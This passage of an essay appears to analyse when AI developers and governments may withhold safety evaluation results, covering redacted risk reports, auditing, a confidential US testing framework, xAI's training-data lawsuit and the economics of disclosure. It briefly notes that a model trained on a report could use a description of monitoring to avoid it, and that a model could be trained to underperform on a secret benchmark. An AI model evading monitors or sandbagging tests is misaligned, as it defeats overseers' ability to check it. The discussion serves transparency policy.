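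With this kind of secrecy, someone who can act on the information receives it, and a deadline applies even if they do nothing. Under the 2025 practice, the public also knows from the start that a flaw exists. Withheld evaluation results often have none of these features. OpenAI had an obvious party to inform about the Medicare breach, but it had no deadline.

The comparison with software is limited because a programmer can often close a hole in a program completely, while retraining a model may only make a fault rarer. The developer may then have no repair to wait for, and publishing the full attack method after 90 days could leave everyone exposed. A better rule for models would set a deadline for disclosing that the fault exists and how serious it is, while letting the attack method stay private for longer. Customers need to know about a fault at least as much when the developer can't fix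 it.

### Who gets to read the full text?

Tiered disclosure withholds more than delay does, because some readers never get the full version. In its Risk Reports, Anthropic assesses the dangers its models pose and the protections against them, but removes some passages before publication. When it rewrote its safety framework in February 2026, it provided for outside review of these reports in some circumstances. The reviewers would see all or nearly all of a report's text and publish their opinion.

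Readers can see that a marked redaction removes something, but not whether the missing text matters. Suppose a company publishes a report that rates the risk of sabotage as very low, with one paragraph blacked out. If the missing paragraph describes how the company's monitoring works, removing it protects security, because a thief or even a later model trained on the report could use the description to avoid the monitoring. But if the missing paragraph is an admission that the monitoring covers only half of the company's internal use, the redaction hides a fact that could overturn the report's conclusion.

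Outsiders cannot tell these cases apart by reading the redacted report, so a statement from an independent reviewer would help. STREAM already recommends one for biological tests. The statement could be a single sentence, such as "The removed text describes the monitoring system, and nothing in it weakens the conclusion." The developer should also give the general reason for each redaction and a date for reconsidering it. These measures won't work if the company can veto what the reviewer writes.

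Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public transparency can't produce justified trust by itself, because many details are rightly confidential and take expertise to interpret. They propose giving auditors secure access to non-public material such as model internals, training processes, governance records and interviews with staff. Boards, executives and in some cases regulators would read the auditors' full report, and the public would get a summary or a redacted version.

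The proposal has four levels of assurance, so that readers know how much an auditor could check. At the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. At the highest, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the second level as a near-term goal for the leading developers and concede that the top two aren't yet feasible. A company could therefore still mislead its auditor to some extent, even when the report is well audited.

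Several of the proposal's rules protect readers who will never see the full text. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships. Standard terms would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and companies could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. Findings would also lapse when their assumptions no longer held, so an audit of the March version of a model would not apply to the version that replaced it in May. Some co-authors work for organisations that assess models, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have a professional interest in more auditing. That is a weak reason to doubt these rules, because most of them would constrain auditors.

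American companies have promised less. On 29 September 2026, several large developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls. According to a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), an independent committee of each company's board will review reports from internal teams and outside auditors. The companies later agreed to hire the auditors by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Neither account mentions publishing a version of the audits, which Illinois law will require.

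### The confidential US testing framework

The largest dispute over secrecy in 2026 concerned the government's own testing. In an executive order signed on 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, President Trump told agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models meet that threshold.

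The order also called for a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", a selected group that gets the model early. The order did not describe this framework as classified, and it ruled out using the section to create mandatory licensing.

Within days, officials told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's civilian testing unit, to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. A letter from Senator Budd's office (2026) praised the unit for publicly showing how Chinese models compared with American ones and where they had security weaknesses. Buyers of those models had been able to use that information.

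On 3 August an official announced that the framework was complete. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes the official as saying that just because things are unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Selected companies attended a briefing the next day. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing people familiar with the meetings, reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks but doesn't clearly define either term. The government must keep the models in high-security environments and log who uses them. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September reports that even the companies had to rely largely on memory for the details.

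Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public access to federal records unless an exemption applies. It sued four agencies on 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026) says the group is asking only for the framework's text, the terms, the participants and the criteria for access, not for the classified benchmarks or thresholds.

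The first release was 132 pages from the White House science office. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) found nearly all of it redacted. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request, and The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the two sides reached an agreement in September. But on 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes them from the government's letter and index:

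| Records | Pages | Stated grounds |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information; privileged government communications |
| Draft executive order, dated 24 May, cited as the record on legal authority | 7 | Privileged government communications |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners | 46 | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

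The letter says that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security" and that the agencies can't reasonably separate out any part for release. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims.

### Do the government's reasons cover all 60 pages?

There are good reasons to keep a benchmark secret. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) criticises the order but accepts that classifying the benchmark stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can and can't detect. If the test were published, a developer could also train a model to do badly on it and so keep the model below the threshold.

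Protect Democracy (2026) submitted to the court an article by a former White House science official, who argued that the value of trusted, independent testing standards outweighs any risk of revealing them to adversaries. His claim seems too strong for the test questions, since a test that every developer has seen is hard to trust. It is more convincing for the rules about who runs the tests and what happens afterwards.

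The government also has a reasonable argument for not naming the trusted partners, since a list of the organisations holding an unreleased model would be very useful to anyone who wanted to steal it. The government says it derived the names from customer lists that companies submitted in confidence. It could still publish the number of partners and the criteria for choosing them, which would let outsiders check for favouritism without naming the partners.

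The government's weakest claim is that it can release no part of the seven-page framework. Passages about how agencies store and guard the models might help a thief, but the government could redact them. The definition of a covered model would do little to help anyone attack a hospital, and reporters have already published the gist of it. The national security exemption also applies only to properly classified information, and claiming it is hard to reconcile with the order and the official's remark in August. However, officials may have classified the document later, or the official may have been speaking loosely.

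Critics with very different politics accept that there may be good reasons to withhold parts of the White House's AI testing framework, but they object to withholding all of it. In a letter organised by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), signatories including the left-leaning Public Citizen and the free-market Americans for Prosperity asked for the framework's standards, requirements and structure. In Homeland Security Newswire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute likewise favours "specific, targeted restrictions" over hiding the whole process. These critics disagree about how strict the testing should be. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which also signed the letter, fears a "de facto licensing regime", while Americans for Responsible Innovation has pushed for enforceable federal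 rules.

Secrecy may even weaken security. Semafor reported industry concern that companies left out of the briefing would not volunteer their models, because they knew too little about the process. The White House did not respond when asked why it was keeping the framework private.

### What does a secret review do for users?

A confidential review can protect people who never hear about it. Suppose 20 new models go through review, four have a serious flaw, and the reviewers persuade developers to fix two of them. Someone who picks one of the 20 at random then has a 10% chance of getting a flawed model, down from 20%. Early access can also help trusted partners repair their systems before attackers get the model.

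But the review doesn't help her choose, because she can't tell which two models are still flawed. She may not know which models the government looked at. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* notes that neither the companies nor the administration has to publish the results or say who took part. She also can't treat a model's release as proof that it passed, since the framework is voluntary and the order rules out mandatory licensing.

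A developer could easily make a secret review sound like an endorsement. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted its Astra model for review and called the process "productive". That may be true, but a review can be productive whether it finds many problems or none. A company that advertised a model as "government-tested" while withholding an unfavourable result would be telling a half-truth that readers had no way to detect.

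Developers can disclose findings from government testing, as Anthropic did when it included even the critical conclusions of the UK AI Security Institute in its June card. After an American review, a developer could at least state which version the government reviewed, on what dates, and whether the reviewers asked for changes. If the developer didn't make a requested change, it should tell customers, even if the details have to stay secret.

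Many users, though, would not learn what they need from the withheld result. The benchmark in the June order measures cyber capabilities, so the helpline could read the whole classified file and still not know how the model talks to someone in distress.

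## Does competition justify withholding, or should it force disclosure?

Developers often have commercial as well as security reasons for withholding results, and the Seoul commitments partly exempt sensitive commercial information from disclosure. But according to a well-known economic argument, competition should push a company to publish if it can prove how good its product is, because buyers will assume the worst of a company that doesn't.

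### The commercial case for silence

OpenAI made an early version of the commercial case for withholding in its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4. It declined to describe the model's size and architecture, the computing power behind it, or how it had assembled the data and trained the model, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. Yet the same document included a system card of about 60 pages that disclosed many of the safety findings, with examples of dangerous answers from an early version. Anthropic's June 2026 card made a similar distinction between technical details and safety findings.

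A developer that wants to keep its safety results private can argue that a detailed report shows rivals how it tests and protects its models, and that writing one delays the launch. It can also argue that publishing the results loses customers. Suppose two developers sell equally safe models, each of which gives a harmful reply in 2% of conversations, but only one publishes the figure. A helpline that reads the figure may well choose the other model because it has seen no evidence of harmful replies from it.

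There is some evidence for this last worry. Anthropic faced a backlash after it disclosed Fable 5's hidden limit. The rewards for openness also look small. According to the main transparency index, large companies probably gain little from a very good ranking.

### xAI's suit over training data

The argument about copying has reached the courts in a dispute over training data. Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required generative AI developers to post a high-level summary of the datasets they train on. xAI sued three days before the law took effect. In its complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), xAI calls training datasets "valuable precisely because they are not public". According to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*, the company also said the law "hands competitors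 a roadmap" to how it develops its models.

Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* sets out xAI's three constitutional arguments. The company says that California is unlawfully compelling it to speak, that forcing it to reveal trade secrets amounts to destroying its property, and that the law is too vague.

In early March Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. Brittain (2026), in *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law*, reports that he found xAI had not shown at this stage that it was likely to win. xAI appealed, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reports. The appeal court heard the case on 18 November and had published no decision ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies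 to reveal their training data?*

The copying argument looks weak against this law. Hattingh, in a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have already published their summaries. They compete with xAI and have just as much to lose, although they may have kept their summaries vague. Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, compare the required summary to an ingredient label and point out that the law doesn't demand source code or model weights. Rashkovich's organisation has filed a brief against xAI, so he is not neutral, but the comparison is fair because an ingredient label doesn't tell rivals how to make the product.

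xAI also argued that consumers don't care about training data. Most probably don't, but Whitmer and Rashkovich give an example that some would care about. Researchers found child sexual abuse material in a dataset behind one of the first popular image generators, and they could find it only because they were able to look inside.

The free-speech argument matters more for safety reports than the trade-secret argument. xAI wants the appeals court to apply "strict scrutiny", a test that few laws survive. The lower court used an intermediate test, and California is asking for a more lenient one. Transformer reports that legal experts worry a broad ruling for xAI could threaten the safety-reporting laws in California, Illinois and New York. Rashkovich expects California to win.

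### What a rival learns from a safety result

Publishing a safety evaluation can cost a developer money in two ways. If it reveals how the developer built an unusually good filter, a rival can build the same filter. If it reveals that the model gives harmful replies in 3% of conversations, a customer such as a helpline may buy from someone else. The second loss doesn't involve a trade secret, because the developer loses the sale when the customer learns what it would be buying. A rule that let companies withhold results to avoid this kind of loss would give the most protection to the worst products.

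Most headline results reveal very little know-how. A rival that reads "3% harmful replies in long conversations" doesn't learn how to get the rate down to 1%. Once a model is on sale, a well-funded rival can also test it, subject to the terms of service, and has specialists to judge the answers. The helpline, as a customer, has neither the money nor the specialists to do this, so it loses more information than the rival does when the developer withholds the figure.

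Some parts of an evaluation contain valuable secrets. A description of how a developer trained its safeguard classifiers could save a competitor months of work, and so could a set of 500 test conversations that clinicians have written and checked. A developer can leave out both and still publish the evaluation score.

The best commercial argument for silence is that publishing a safety assessment of an unreleased model nobody outside the company knows about would reveal to rivals that it exists and roughly how capable it is, and they might hurry their own releases. California's confidential reports on internal use already address this concern, which mostly disappears once the model is launched.

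### When an honest finding would stop the company

Competition can also distort an evaluation's result before anyone decides whether to publish it. Anthropic built its original 2023 safety framework on if-then commitments, which required the company to have certain safeguards in place if a model exceeded a certain capability level. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of the framework, describes how this approach affected the people judging the models.

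The framework's higher thresholds seemed to require Anthropic to protect its models from theft by state-backed attackers. Anthropic's leaders thought its models had a reasonable chance of reaching those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such protection in that time without pausing development, or slowing it so much that the effect would be similar. Rivals would have carried on, so declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could have been "extremely damaging to the company". He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities, but he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls.

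Competitive pressure matters most when the evidence is unclear, as it often is. Anthropic turned on stronger protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make an adequate case that the risk from weapons was low. Karnofsky wrote more than nine months later that the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Honest experts could disagree about such a model, and a company with a lot at stake might favor the expert whose view suits it.

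Karnofsky's remedy was to remove the penalty. Under the new framework, Anthropic no longer implies that it will pause on its own, and it publishes Risk Reports that are supposed to describe the level of risk, whatever it is. He expects honesty to be easier when a conclusion doesn't trigger drastic consequences. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* likewise notes that the old incentive not to declare thresholds could have given a misleading picture of the risk.

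Karnofsky's admission of pressure is credible because it doesn't flatter his employer, but the remedy is more convenient for Anthropic. Commenters on the post at the forum LessWrong objected that the company had broken a promise that people had based career decisions on, and one raised the financial interests of those involved. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specifics about who promised what. Anthropic could have kept the consequence and let an outside evaluator decide whether a model had crossed the line. Publishing the scores beside the verdict would also let readers see how close the call was.

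One detail in Karnofsky's account favours publication. After Anthropic published a report on its safeguards, staff considering a change often remarked that they would have to explain it in the next update. He thought this discouraged changes that would increase risk but did not rule out any particular one.

### Why buyers should treat silence as bad news

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines someone selling closed boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are in each box and may say nothing, but not lie. If a label reads "at least six apples", a sensible buyer concludes the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. If there is no label, she concludes the box is empty. The seller therefore does best by stating the true number.

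Suppose developers' safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and none of them publish. Buyers assume each model scores the average, 50, so every developer with a score above 50 gains by publishing. The rest now average 25, so those above 25 publish too, which lowers the average of those remaining to 12.5. This continues until only a developer with a score of 0 has no reason to publish. Economists call this unravelling.

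Grossman thought the result fairly obvious for competitive markets and showed that it holds even for a monopolist. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion about a salesman who can conceal facts but can't misreport them. If they are right about a market, a law that compels disclosure there adds nothing to a law against lying, but their assumptions hold much less well for AI models than for apples.

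| Assumption | For a box of apples | For an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| The seller can't lie | A false label is easy to prove | Roughly true of exact figures, but not of vague claims such as "our safest model yet" |
| Checking is free | The buyer opens the box and counts | Outsiders can't repeat many tests, and judging the answers can be expensive |
| Publishing is free | A label costs almost nothing | A report takes staff time, and some details help rivals or attackers |
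| The seller knows the quality, and buyers know this | The seller packed the box | Buyers often can't tell whether a developer ran a test |
| Buyers notice when something is missing | One number says everything | A developer may hold hundreds of results |
| Buyers think about the seller's motives | They treat an unlabelled box as empty | Many buyers probably don't |

Milgrom recognised the problem in the fifth row. His main result assumes that a buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". He also considered a buyer who can take in only some of the facts, and found that the seller may then report only the most favourable ones.

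Suppose a developer has 20 test scores and buyers have time to read only five. It publishes its best five, the lowest of which is 90. Buyers correctly assume that the other 15 are no higher than 90. But those 15 could all lie between 80 and 90 or between 10 and 40, and the published summary would look the same. A selective summary can therefore leave even very suspicious buyers unable to tell a good model from a bad one.

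### Developers with nothing to show

The fourth assumption fails most often, because a developer may have no result to disclose. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information that would change their company's share price but not its future earnings. In his model, outsiders can't tell a manager who is hiding bad news from one who has no news.

Suppose again that safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, but half of the developers never ran the test. Buyers value each silent developer at the average for all silent developers. A developer with a score publishes it if it beats that average, so those scoring below some cut-off, t, stay silent.

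Out of every 100 developers, 50 have no result, and their models would average 50 if someone tested them. Another 50 × t/100, or t/2, have a result below the cut-off, and these average t/2. The average of the whole silent group is therefore:

(50 × 50 + t/2 × t/2) ÷ (50 + t/2)

A developer exactly at the cut-off does equally well either way, so this average must equal t:

2,500 + t²/4 = 50t + t²/2

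Multiplying by 4 and collecting the terms gives:

t² + 200t − 10,000 = 0

The positive solution is t = −100 + √20,000, or about 41.4.

About 21 of the 50 developers with results therefore hide them, and unravelling stops there. The hidden scores average 21, but buyers can't distinguish these developers from the 50 that never tested, so they value both groups' models at 41. This hurts the developers that never tested, whose models are worth 50 on average.

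If only 10% of developers had no result, the cut-off would fall to about 24, and if every developer had a result, it would fall to 0. So if a rule required every developer to run the test, and buyers knew this, developers could publish many results they would otherwise hide, without being ordered to.

Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* also covers a model by Robert Verrecchia in which disclosure harms the company that discloses, which is close to what developers claim. Suppose developers' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and publishing harms a developer as much as losing 10 points would, because of the delay and what rivals learn. Outsiders assume that a silent developer has the average score of all silent developers, so a developer at the cut-off score t gets t/2 by keeping quiet and t − 10 by publishing. These are equal when t is 20. Every silent developer would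 then have a score below 20, even though each could honestly say that it would have published if competition hadn't made publishing harmful. Everyone keeps quiet only when the harm reaches 50 points, and outsiders then learn nothing about quality from silence.

### Do real buyers take the hint?

All these models assume that buyers draw the right conclusion from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory game where one player had private information and could reveal it to another. The informed players disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many of the others weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. Those who withheld information usually expected this, and their expectations were accurate on average.

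A laboratory game is much simpler than buying an AI model, and a large company's purchasing team may be more suspicious than the players were. But buyers in this market get little of the feedback that might correct their mistakes. A charity, for example, chooses a helpline model perhaps once a year and may never learn what the developer left out.

In the earlier example, if trusting buyers valued every silent developer at 50, all 25 developers with results below 50 would hide them, instead of 21. The silent group would average about 42, so buyers would overrate silent models by about 8 points on average and overpay for them.

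### Would a common duty protect candid developers?

If every developer had to publish the same result on launch day, the two equally safe models would both have a published rate of 2%, and the candid developer would no longer lose the helpline's business by disclosing it. If the other model's true rate were 4%, its developer would rightly lose the sale. Delay would also be less of a disadvantage, because nobody could gain two weeks on a rival by skipping the report.

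That works only if developers report the same test. Fable 5's results on self-harm, for example, were 58% in long conversations without a system prompt and more than 99% on single messages. If two developers had identical models with results like these, one that published only the single-message figure would look far safer than one that published only the long-conversation figure. A general duty to "report safety results" would therefore still put whoever ran the harder test at a disadvantage.

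The disclosure duty must also cover the risks that customers care about. California's covers only catastrophic risks, so a company that discloses its model's harmful replies to distressed callers is still at a disadvantage to one that says nothing.

A reporting duty would not have removed the pressure that Karnofsky described, either. One company might have to stop development over a score that required nothing of a competitor with a looser framework, so the stricter company would still be tempted to interpret its results generously. Preventing that requires the same consequences for every company with the same results, or at least someone independent to judge those results.

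### What happened when drug companies had to report

Medicine has had a common disclosure duty long enough to judge its effects. Since 2007, US law has required sponsors of many clinical trials to register them publicly and post their results, usually within a year of completion. In the register, sponsors state in advance the main outcome each trial will measure.

Registering trials publicly seems to have made published results less favourable. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, when the public register opened, 17 found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later. Researchers who had named their main outcome in advance could no longer choose a more favourable one afterwards. The comparison doesn't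 prove that registration caused the drop, because medicine changed in other ways too. For example, new drugs may have had to beat better ordinary care.

Compulsory reporting has worked less well. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre (2020) checked 4,209 clinical trials whose results were due under US law. Sponsors had posted results for 41% of them on time, and for 64% including late results. The regulator could impose heavy daily fines but had not done so.

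Registration did not end selective reporting either. In a 2019 study, Goldacre and colleagues compared 67 trials published in five leading medical journals with their original plans. They found discrepancies they thought needed correcting in 58 of the trials, such as a planned outcome that had been dropped or a new one added without disclosure.

Still, the researchers could count the late results and dropped outcomes because the sponsors had put their plans on record. Outsiders can't do this for AI developers because they have no list of the tests the developers ran. In the example with the cut-off of 41, a register would show which developers without a published score had run the test. Buyers could then tell the 21 that were hiding a score from the 50 that had none, and most of the 21 would be better off publishing.

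An AI developer runs far more tests than a drug company runs trials, and many of the developer's tests are informal and on versions it never releases, so registering every one would be pointless. A register could cover only the tests that a developer's safety framework relies on, and record each test's model version, main measure and the date its result is due. To keep rivals from learning about unreleased models, developers could file the entries privately with a regulator or auditor, who would publish them on launch day. Customers could then see which results were missing before signing a contract.
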